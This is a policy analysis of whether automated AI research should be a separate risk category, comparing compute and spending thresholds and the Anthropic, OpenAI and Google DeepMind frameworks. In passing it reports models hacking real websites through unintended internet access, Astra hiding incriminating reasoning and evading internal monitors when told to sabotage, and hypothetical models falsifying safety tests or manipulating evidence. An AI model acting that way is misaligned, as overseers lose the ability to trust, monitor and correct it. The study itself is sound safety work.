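A company could gain power over outsiders by keeping its best models to itself. Companies often use new models internally before releasing them, and Toner and colleagues expect the gap between private and public models to grow if research accelerates. Officials, journalists and rival companies would then have weaker tools than the company they were trying to restrain. If research became highly automated, the companies with the most chips would gain the most, because they could run the most automated researchers.

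The same could happen between states. In their September paper, Chan and colleagues argue that existing checks on power work only while no one can vastly outthink and outperform everyone else. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for instance in cyberattack, and its rivals might strike first to prevent this. In the longer run, if a government had automated its main functions, a seizure of power would need the cooperation of fewer people.

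Power over people outside a company depends much more on research accelerating than power inside the company does. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another. If both automate their research and progress becomes ten times as fast, a three-month lead equals 30 months of progress at today's pace. Without acceleration, a private lead might still be valuable, but rivals would have a better chance of limiting its effects.

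Leads also tend to shrink as ideas and models spread, and Chan and colleagues accept that this could help preserve checks on power. But it would also make dangerous capabilities more widely available, and Clymer and colleagues are unsure whether that would help attackers or defenders more. Open models could also fall further behind if companies stopped releasing their best systems. No company or state has yet had a very large lead, so the case that one would be dangerous rests mostly on reasoning about what its holder could do.

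### Could existing categories cover both?

Opponents of a new category can reply that weakened oversight is a form of loss of control and that concentration of power is a political risk. Google DeepMind has already merged research automation with misalignment in its safety framework.

Whether this argument works depends on how broadly policymakers define loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines it as a hypothetical state in which an AI system goes so far beyond its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. The table applies that definition and the idea of a political risk to five cases.

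| Case | Loss of control? | Political risk? |
|---|---|---|
| A model secretly falsifies a safety test | Yes, if people cannot stop or correct it | No |
| An obedient model passes on a fault that nobody notices | No, unless its successor escapes control | No |
| An employee uses AI agents to plant a hidden flaw | No, if the agents follow instructions | Only if the aim is power |
| A company keeps a decisive research lead to itself | No | Yes |
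| A company replaces most of its researchers with AI | Not while the others can step in | Possibly, but no one need have abused any power |

A definition of loss of control that included the loss of understanding that comes before it would cover most of the first danger. Policymakers would also have to change the tests, because an obedient model with a blind spot would pass a test for whether it tries to escape or deceive people. Ordinary quality control could deal with some accidental faults, and security rules could deal with rogue employees, so neither necessarily needs its own category.

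Concentration of power is a political risk, but calling it one does not put anyone in charge of preventing it. Competition law deals mainly with mergers and market conduct, and a company could hold a large research lead without selling anything. Constitutions limit governments, but courts, legislators and voters can enforce those limits only if they know what is happening.

If policymakers moved both dangers to other categories, their shared cause, the removal of people from the research, would be the main thing left over. Suppose a company replaces 900 of its 1,000 researchers with AI. An official responsible for loss of control asks whether the remaining 100 can shut the systems down, and they can. A competition authority finds no merger and no abuse of a dominant position. Each might reasonably leave the matter to the other, even though fewer people now understand the company's models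 and fewer could refuse an order or warn the public.

A rule could fill this gap by requiring the company to keep enough people who understand its research and to report large changes in their number or role. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could also place independent auditors or supervisors inside some AI companies, and cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a model. Legislators could put these duties in a standalone category or in general rules on internal deployment. Either way, the duties could begin before a company had fully automated its research, and they would not depend on measuring how fast AI was progressing.

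## The alternative of relying on other risk domains and general thresholds

People who accept that automated AI research raises risk can still argue that it doesn't need its own category, because rules on biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, together with general rules for large developers, already cover any company that automates its research. Much of this argument is sound, but a December 2026 disclosure by Anthropic undermined the most common way of deciding which developers the general rules cover.

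### From a list of harms to a safeguard

The downstream approach begins with threat modelling, in which developers and outside experts work out how a model could lead to severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum explains that analysts can start from a catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon, and ask how a model might contribute. They can also start from something a model can do and ask how someone might misuse it. Either way, they need a scenario specific enough to test.

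Testers then measure that ability. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a simulation in which novices attempt the core steps of a biological attack, with and without access to the model. If, hypothetically, 4 out of 40 succeed without the model and 14 out of 40 succeed with it, the model has raised the success rate from 10% to 35%.

If the result crosses the threshold, the company adds safeguards and then decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model or continue training it. The test is the same whether people or AI agents did the research.

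Developers disagree about what to compare a model with. Some use a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, while others count only the risk a model adds to what is already on the market. The Forum warns that the second method can lead to "risk creep". Acceleration would make this worse. If rivals released a slightly more dangerous model every month, each would add little to the last, and the danger could grow substantially without any company crossing a threshold. A fixed baseline avoids this, but a careful company may have to hold back a model while its rivals release theirs.

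### The case for regulating the harms

Harm is easier to measure than the acceleration of AI research. A trial with novices has a control group and a result that a sceptic can check. But when METR assessed acceleration at Anthropic, much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to conclude from it.

This advantage shrinks as models improve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releasing models partly by showing that the risk stays below some limit. A test can show this only while the model fails it. Once a model passes every test, its developers can't tell from the tests how capable it is.

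A separate category could also duplicate existing duties. Suppose a model crosses both a cyber threshold and a research-automation threshold, and each requires the company to protect the model's weights from theft. The company will have to prove twice that it has done so, perhaps to officials with different standards. But this objection doesn't apply to duties that the other domains lack, such as reporting how much of its research the company has automated.

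The downstream approach also leaves ordinary research alone. A company can let agents run all its experiments as long as the resulting models stay below the thresholds, and nobody has to define AI research. Such a definition may have to be very broad. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) wanted to limit the computing power that companies use to improve AI, and decided it was better to include harmless work than to miss work that speeds up progress. They note that the simplest robust definition would cover everything an AI company does. That might be tolerable in a temporary emergency measure, but a permanent rule that broad would burden much harmless research.

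### Thresholds based on size

Legislators usually decide who must run the tests by setting size thresholds. California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the National Law Review, the law's most demanding duties apply to developers that also had revenue of over $500 million in the previous calendar year.

If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million.

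Other bills base their thresholds on spending. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that would cover any organisation that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. At the prices above, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, so Michigan's single-model threshold is nearly 30 times lower than California's. The federal FRONTIER Act uses both revenue and development spending to decide which companies face its strictest duties.

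General thresholds can cover automated AI research without naming it. If every large developer must assess the catastrophic risks of the models it uses internally, a company that hands its experiments to agents has to assess those agents. A regulator can tell from a company's financial accounts whether it is covered, without judging how automated its research is. The drawback is that a company where AI does 5% of the research has the same formal duties as one where it does 95%.

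Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the company's models are. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before earning anything. Such a venture would fall outside the FRONTIER Act's top tier, which requires both high spending and high revenue. King proposes making either one sufficient.

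### The December 2026 compute disclosure

Training compute seemed a better guide to danger because larger training runs had generally produced more capable models. But most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Radar Digital attributes this finding to Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic's chief science officer published on 4 December 2026. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the initial run. California's law counts that training too, so these models fall below its threshold.

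A company can therefore advance the frontier with models that the law does not classify as frontier models. This does not exempt Anthropic, because one larger model is enough to make it a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter replying to backslashN, noted that the statement does not rule out that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models used more compute. But duties attached to each frontier model, such as publishing a report on its release, would not cover the smaller models.

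California's legislators had prepared for the opposite problem. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that as computing advanced, more models might cross the threshold and bring in more developers than intended. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The state's technology department now makes annual recommendations, and the legislature has to act on them. The FRONTIER Act uses the same 10^26 figure and, as King complains, lets officials raise it but not lower it.

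Automated AI research would make a fixed compute threshold go out of date faster, because better algorithms are one of its main products. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, roughly the recent pace, developers who need 5 × 10^26 operations to build a model today will need fewer than 10^26 to build an equally capable one in about 18 months. If automation doubles the pace, so that efficiency rises ninefold a year, they will reach that point in about nine months.

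The obvious fix is a lower threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said a threshold of 10^25 operations would burden smaller developers. The article puts that threshold at about a hundredth of the compute used by leading models. Kaplan's disclosure two days later weakened that comparison, since some frontier models evidently used less than ten times the proposed threshold. The worry about small firms is still reasonable, but a spending condition would largely address it. A law that covered models above 10^25 operations only if the developer also spent $100 million a year on research would exempt nearly every university laboratory.

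A spending threshold is also likely to stay useful for longer than a compute threshold as algorithms improve. A frontier company that can train each model more cheaply will probably use the savings to run more experiments, so its total research budget may not fall.

A capability threshold would avoid using compute as a proxy. King suggests that a model should also count as a frontier model if it scores high enough on any of a set of benchmarks chosen and updated by the Department of Commerce. But a developer would have to test its model to find out whether the law applied. Legislators could require a few cheap screening tests for models above a very low compute threshold, and reserve the remaining duties for models that scored well. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* similarly suggests keeping compute metrics, reviewing them periodically and adding evaluations.

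### A company whose progress doubles

Suppose a company's best model scores 70 on a cyber test, the threshold is 100, and its models are improving by 5 points a month. They will reach the threshold in six months. If the safeguards take four months to build, the company must start within two months.

Automation then doubles the pace to 10 points a month. The models will now reach the threshold in three months, so the company should have started building safeguards a month ago. But the downstream approach requires nothing yet, because no model has crossed the threshold. If the company tests every six months, it may not find out until three months after a model crosses it. General thresholds don't help either, because the company's revenue and spending may not have changed.

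Better testing rules would solve most of this. The company could test after every gain of a certain size instead of at fixed intervals, and start on safeguards once it was within four months of the threshold. It would start at a score of 80 at the old pace and 60 at the new one. To know when to start, it would have to know how fast its models were improving. The downstream approach therefore still requires measuring speed, but only for one ability at a time, which is easier than measuring the acceleration of AI as a whole.

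### A model that becomes dangerous after AI-led research

The downstream approach works much better once a model has crossed a threshold. If a model can break into well-defended networks, the existing cyber safeguards apply in full, even if AI agents chose and ran the experiments used to develop it. Preliminary evidence of what its Astra model could do was enough for OpenAI to restrict it in August 2026. A separate category for automated AI research would have added little protection against a cyberattack.

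How the ability arose still affects what the company should do next. If the agents found a general training method, it may have improved the model's biological abilities too, and the company should repeat its biological tests immediately. If nobody on the staff understands why the model improved, the company will have trouble predicting what its successor can do. A cyber rule could address both problems by requiring the company to explain how a model came to cross the threshold.

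Safeguards that apply only on release would also let a company use the model internally to develop its successor. To prevent that, the rule has to cover internal deployment, which it can do without making automated AI research a separate risk category.

### A small developer with frontier abilities

Suppose twelve people rent AI agents, use them to find more efficient training methods, and build a model that matches the frontier. The training run costs $20 million, which buys about 1.4 × 10^25 operations at the prices above, and the developer spends $40 million that year. The developer is below California's compute and revenue thresholds and Michigan's annual spending threshold. If the developer also has no safety framework, nobody has to test the model.

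Only a capability threshold would cover this developer, and the regulator would still have to learn that the model existed. If the developer published the weights, outsiders could test the model within days, but it would be too late to impose safeguards. A standalone category would not solve this problem, because research automation would be just as hard to detect. A supplier of research agents might detect it, because it can see what its customers ask for. Anthropic already limits the use of Claude Fable 5 for frontier AI development, according to EconoTimes.

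Small developers may find it hard to get this far. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help more as training runs get larger. In a hypothetical example, one improvement makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A developer with little computing power would gain less from the same discovery, and might discard it after a disappointing small experiment.

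Anthropic's figures have made people less confident that computing power will keep small developers out. backslashN worries that computing clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be enough to build dangerous models, if they aren't already. Nesov roughly estimates that a model as capable as the first version of Fable 5 would still need about 10^26 operations, even with the latest efficiencies. A well-funded start-up could afford that, but twelve people with $20 million could not.

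### Old tests, unreleased models and unlisted dangers

A model can become more dangerous after it has passed its tests. Evaluators usually limit how much computing power an agent can use on a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising this limit changes how capable the agent appears and how fast frontier AI seems to be advancing. As computing gets cheaper, an attacker can therefore afford to get more out of the same model. Regulators could require new tests when the cost of running a model falls substantially, as well as when the company updates it.

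Unreleased models are a bigger gap. Fist and colleagues explain that California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks that cover internally deployed models. But neither state's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had opposed California's law, SB 53, but asked the state to strengthen it after the break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Legislators could extend incident reporting without creating a new category. But a general duty to report incidents would not provide disclosure specific to automated research, which Fist and colleagues found that neither law requires.

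Some dangers fall outside the existing risk domains. The Frontier Model Forum says that some developers look for others by studying how people use their released models and by consulting experts from other fields. They can then add a domain to their frameworks. But studying customers reveals little about a model that only the company's own agents use. Tests of models would also miss a dangerous concentration of research power.

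### Adding a duty triggered by speed

A hybrid approach could keep the existing risk domains and add requirements that apply when AI improves faster than a set rate. The company would then have to test more often, start work on safeguards earlier and inform the government. This would help when a company's rate of progress doubles, but someone would have to choose how to measure progress.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on pretraining loss, among other measures. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before it goes through later stages of training, and lower is better. Companies would agree not to cross each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models.

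Data from Anthropic and METR suggest that loss alone would be a poor trigger. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. A limit on loss would have missed that improvement. It could also cause false alarms. METR estimated that since the start of 2026, loss at OpenAI had fallen four to ten times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025, without a matching acceleration in capabilities. Kaplan adds that limiting only pretraining could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may bring its own safety risks. Anthropic would instead combine tests of a finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and AI's role in developing new systems.

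Benchmarks are not a simple replacement. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that a benchmark can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, so it can't show whether progress is accelerating. Measures in real units, such as the length of tasks a model can complete, are less open to this objection. Different indexes can also give different results. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos represented about six months of progress in 2.2 months on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version differs from Epoch AI's because it includes more coding and agentic tasks. If companies could choose the index, they could pick one that kept them below the trigger.

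Something other than automation could also set off a speed trigger. After METR's study of Anthropic, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI and Anthropic had each sped up about twofold just once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. On this view, both may have sped up because they adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. If so, a duty to test more often would still make sense, but a restriction on automated research would target the wrong cause.

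Fist and colleagues propose a stronger response that would apply only under conditions set in advance. They want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to write guidelines with advice from AI companies, chip makers and independent evaluators. The guidelines would define unacceptable risk from automated AI research, specify how much human oversight the research needs, and include a plan for how a company could shift its resources and stay commercially viable.

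Fist and colleagues suggest several possible thresholds without endorsing any. One is a set rate of improvement on benchmarks that models have not yet mastered. Others are tied to particular dangers, such as an AI system finding an efficient attack on a widely used form of encryption, or being able to design and make an effective biological weapon below a certain cost. If a threshold were crossed, the government would consider moving resources out of automated AI research, but the move would not be automatic. Fist and colleagues do not think today's automation justifies such a move, and they say that progress under this policy could still be much faster than it is now.

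The main attraction is that people who disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is coming could still agree on what to do if one began. But they would first have to agree on the thresholds, which Fist and colleagues leave to later analysis. Even considering a response could take too long if progress were already very fast. If only the United States enforced the policy, Chinese companies might gain an advantage. An international agreement would need better ways to check how countries use their chips, and Fist and colleagues say barely 50 people worldwide work on the technology for this.

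*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, without waiting for a speed threshold. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, and independent auditors would check the figures. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, which they think is probably not enough. The cap would restrict research directly and need the kind of definition that the downstream approach avoids.

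The disclosures could be useful even without the cap. If the share of a company's computing power used for capabilities research jumped from 40% to 64%, a regulator could bring forward the next biological and cyber tests without first proving that progress had accelerated.

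## How AI developers classify research automation

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all cover automated AI research in their frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI each give it a standalone category, while Google DeepMind now groups it with misalignment. The three companies' thresholds also measure different things, and Anthropic has rewritten its own several times.

### Anthropic's move from two levels to one

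Anthropic added AI research to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in October 2024. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two reasons. AI that could significantly advance AI development might improve faster than the company could evaluate it, and such AI might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields.

In March 2025 Anthropic split its AI R&D threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It would reach the higher one if it could dramatically speed up "effective scaling", the combined effect of more computing power and better algorithms. At the lower level, Anthropic mainly worried that a model doing routine research inside the company might quietly sabotage it.

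Less than a year later, on 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but admitted that it was getting harder to be confident of this and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) reports that models had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees for that month's risk report.

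Two weeks after the announcement, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the lower level, a threshold it seemed about to cross. The main duty at that level was to explain how Anthropic had dealt with the danger of models pursuing goals of their own. The company's earlier promise to publish a sabotage report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5 already covered that duty. The new policy also listed sabotage as a separate risk.

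The other successor to the old levels is "Automated R&D in key domains". It covers AI systems that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI.

For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, partly because models are probably best at it and partly because it is easier to assess. The company adds that faster AI research alone could make "all of the threats listed above (and more) develop very quickly", referring to chemical and biological weapons and sabotage. Anthropic therefore justifies a standalone category on the grounds that faster AI research is a risk factor for other threats.

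### What Anthropic means by doubling

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) sets two tests for the new category, and meeting either is enough. The substitution test is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. The acceleration test is met if AI capabilities are improving, or will improve, at double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase.

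Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain, because gains in AI multiply. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a combined gain of 3 × 3, or ninefold. At double the rate, two such years of progress fit into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Readers had pointed out that version 3.0 could also refer to a doubling of researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified that it did not.

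Anthropic is most worried about a far more extreme scenario. Its August report, quoted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), describes a gain of between 10³ and 10¹⁰ within a single year. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain, that is about 3 to 10.5 years of progress in one. Even the top of the range is only about ten times the current rate on Anthropic's own scale, not the "billion times current rates" that thezvi jokes about. Anthropic treats a doubling of the current rate as a possible early warning of such a year.

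Version 3.4, which took effect in July, made the acceleration test harder to meet. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest rate Anthropic has seen without significant AI help over at least three generations of models. Suppose capabilities used to improve by 10 points a year without such help. The easy discoveries have since run out, so capabilities would now improve by only 5 points a year without AI, but with its help they still improve by 10. This could count as a doubling under version 3.1, but version 3.4 would require 20 points a year.

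Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if other factors slow progress as much as AI speeds it up, the pace will most likely stay the same. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. That is a good reason if speed is the only concern, but a company could depend on AI for half its progress and still be below the threshold, as long as its models could not replace every researcher. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

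The revision took effect at an awkward time, a week before the cut-off date for the August risk report, in which Anthropic decided that it had not crossed the threshold. thezvi expects any frontier company to change its rules if a model technically crosses a line in a way that seems harmless, and to act with caution if an obviously dangerous model hasn't crossed one. He would prefer companies to honour their thresholds even when they think a case shouldn't count, because a company in a hurry to release a model will usually find a reason not to count it.

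### Anthropic's latest findings

In July 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold. The company judged that the model was comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research and was not close to substituting for Anthropic's researchers and engineers.

The August report also covered a stronger model, known only as Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company does not intend to release it. For the substitution test, Anthropic used a benchmark called CoBench, in which a model must find the root cause of problems that the company's staff have already solved. According to thezvi, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

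This is narrow evidence for such a broad conclusion. Diagnosing a problem that someone has already solved is only part of research, and it doesn't involve deciding what to study. Anthropic also left out tasks that Mythos Preview could already do reliably. That keeps the test difficult, but it means 62.8% understates the share of all such problems Model 2 could diagnose.

Anthropic's interviews with its staff are consistent with the benchmark. Senior researchers still seem hard to replace, but thezvi reports that a substantial number of engineers thought AI could potentially replace junior employees fully within several months. If they are right, Anthropic's models would soon have crossed the lower threshold in the 2025 policy. Under the current policy, nothing in the research category changes until the models can also replace senior staff or the pace of progress doubles.

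On the acceleration test, Anthropic concluded that the pace of progress had not yet doubled. SiliconANGLE reports that the company was less confident of this than before. Webull explains that Anthropic's most concrete tests had begun to saturate, but that the company still rated the overall risk from automated research as low.

The August report also looked at other fields, including robotics, biotechnology, energy and weapons development. One interviewee estimated that AI had sped up robotics research by 10%. In biotechnology, language models had not yet shortened development times much because of physical bottlenecks. The category's name refers to several domains, but nearly all the evidence so far concerns AI research.

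### What happens if Anthropic crosses the threshold

Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 rewrite separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

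Once the research threshold is crossed, Anthropic must give an outside reviewer an almost complete version of a risk report if it redacts the public version so heavily that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and it publishes its findings.

Reaching the threshold also triggers two commitments that depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic clearly has a significant lead, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If every competitor with a similar model can already make such a case, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. The policy does not require Anthropic to pause in a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, which may be the most dangerous situation, though Anthropic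 could still choose to.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are much stricter. A developer at this level should be able to show that neither malicious employees nor even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal its models to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic also suggests controls that would bind even the chief executive. These controls partly address the concern that automation would put too much power in a few people's hands. Anthropic warns that by this point AI systems may be doing much of the research behind the safety case, so developers should consider whether a model has manipulated the evidence.

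In the October update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) said its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate research in these fields "as soon as early 2027". The company is ahead of schedule on some of its preparations. Its automated system for attacking its biological safeguards matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days, compared with weeks or months for the human contests. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour. But many security improvements are not due until July 2027, and the company has retired its main alignment goal in its current form while it considers a replacement.

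The monitoring may not be good enough. thezvi points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites three times. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records. thezvi thinks even the full set of planned safeguards would be inadequate for automated AI research.

Anthropic has also limited how its customers can use its model for AI development. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the model's system card, a document on its abilities and safety, which announces safeguards related to the development of frontier language models. The card refers to the "Acceleration dynamics" section of Anthropic's February risk report. Interconnects accepts the filters for cyberattack and biology as consistent with Anthropic's principles but calls the limits on AI development damaging.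 These limits extend the category to research by outsiders, including competitors, whereas the threshold depends on what happens inside Anthropic.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI tracks three main categories of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Its *Preparedness Framework* covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

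Each category has two levels, High and Critical. All Global News' *OpenAI May Loosen AI Safeguards Amidst Competition* quotes OpenAI as saying that a High model could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while a Critical model could introduce unprecedented new ones. In biology, this is the difference between helping a novice make a known virus and helping an expert design a far worse one.

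OpenAI rates a model High for self-improvement if it helps the company as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would, compared with how they worked in 2024. It rates a model Critical if the model can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would conclude this from either an agent that outperforms human research scientists or the development of a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace lasting several months.

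OpenAI's framework treats automated AI research as a multiplier of other risks at the High level. At the Critical level, the research could also cause harm in its own right, because new capabilities might appear too fast for the company to oversee them or keep control. People usually treat these two views as alternatives. The High levels for biology and hacking also concern existing dangers, so a multiplier can have its own category in OpenAI's framework.

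At the High level, OpenAI requires less for self-improvement than for the other categories, with only security controls against theft and no safeguards against misuse. This is reasonable if the main external danger is that a thief could use the model to speed up a rival project. Security controls do less to address the danger inside the company, where OpenAI's own researchers would be using the model as intended.

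OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during the development of systems with Critical capability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI had not yet specified these safeguards. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had. The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its required safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's commitments, like Anthropic's, therefore depend partly on how careful its competitors are.

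### Is the Critical level too late?

The May 2026 post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the Critical level would come too late, that OpenAI would decide for itself whether a model had crossed it, and that nobody could measure it.

The post's first complaint is about the requirement that progress be five times as fast for several months. By then, according to the post, about three years' worth of progress would have accumulated. That is roughly right if "several" means seven, since seven months at five times the old pace would produce 35 months of progress, but three months would produce only 15. The post contrasts this requirement with Anthropic's threshold of a doubling.

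The contrast between OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds is fair, but the two have different purposes. If capability normally grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, a year at five times that pace would bring a gain of 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold. That is well inside the range of 10³ to 10¹⁰ that Anthropic fears, so OpenAI's speed test detects roughly the event that Anthropic's threshold is supposed to warn of. OpenAI could act earlier if it noticed an agent that outperformed human research scientists, but it would need a convincing way to test for one.

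On self-certification, the post notes that AI self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card without external evaluators. Outsiders also have the least evidence of their own in this category, since they can test a released model's knowledge of biology but can't see how much it speeds up OpenAI's research. Anthropic's threshold has the same weakness, but the company has at least let METR examine its evidence.

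The complaint about measurement is also justified. Measurability is one of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a category, yet according to the post, OpenAI gives no working definition of a generational improvement, no way to compare one generation with another, and no explanation of "several months". If OpenAI released smaller updates more often, for example, it would be unclear how many of them made up a generation.

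The post proposes instead that OpenAI halt when its models can succeed half the time on tasks that take a person two months. An independent body would decide this using METR's method. This threshold is much clearer than OpenAI's wording, but nobody could apply it yet, because two months of full-time work is about 330 hours and METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

### OpenAI's changes since August 2026

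The Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that the Astra model might have Critical cyberattack abilities prompted OpenAI to decide in August that its framework was no longer sufficient. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said it needed a broader approach that extended beyond the framework, which it promised to revise.

The changes mostly apply before models are released. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards at a smaller scale. Its monitoring had concentrated on the internal uses and training runs it thought most dangerous. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at or above the level of its Sol model use tools. If the system flags a likely breach of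 a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

By September, Astra had become the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in any category. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes further restrictions on internal use. Astra had to pass alignment evaluations before staff could use it, and OpenAI then restricted its deployment for a period before making it more widely available inside the company as a coding agent. In November, OpenAI introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe, and a review each time a model moves from research to staff use or from staff use to release.

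These are much the same precautions that someone worried about automated AI research would want, but most of them came from the cyber category and a security incident. This gives some support to opponents of a standalone category, because the rules for one downstream risk domain restricted how a company used a model in its own research, without anyone having to measure acceleration. But this worked only because Astra was also very good at hacking; a model that was just as good at designing training runs but mediocre at cyberattacks would not have triggered the same safeguards.

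Monitoring may also become less effective as models improve. OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to sabotage certain tasks, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. Astra did not generally behave worse than its predecessor, and other tests suggested it was better aligned. The finding is still a problem for any company that plans to automate research with such models and monitor them by reading their reasoning.

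### Google DeepMind and other developers

Google DeepMind merged machine-learning research with misalignment in April 2026, two months after Anthropic separated research automation from sabotage. Google DeepMind's earlier framework, from September 2025, had two critical levels for machine-learning research. A model would reach one if its use had made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It would reach the other if it could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost.

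The merger makes sense if the main danger is a model that sabotages its successors, because the damage would depend on both its research ability and its goals. It fits less well with concerns about speed, since even perfectly obedient models could make progress faster than governments could handle.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the framework | Standalone category | Standalone category | With misalignment since April 2026 |
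| Test based on replacing people | All Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, within five times the cost | An agent better than human research scientists | Any Google team focused on improving AI, at comparable cost (2025 version) |
| Test based on speed | Twice the earlier rate of progress | A new generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Substantially faster than past progress (2025 version) |

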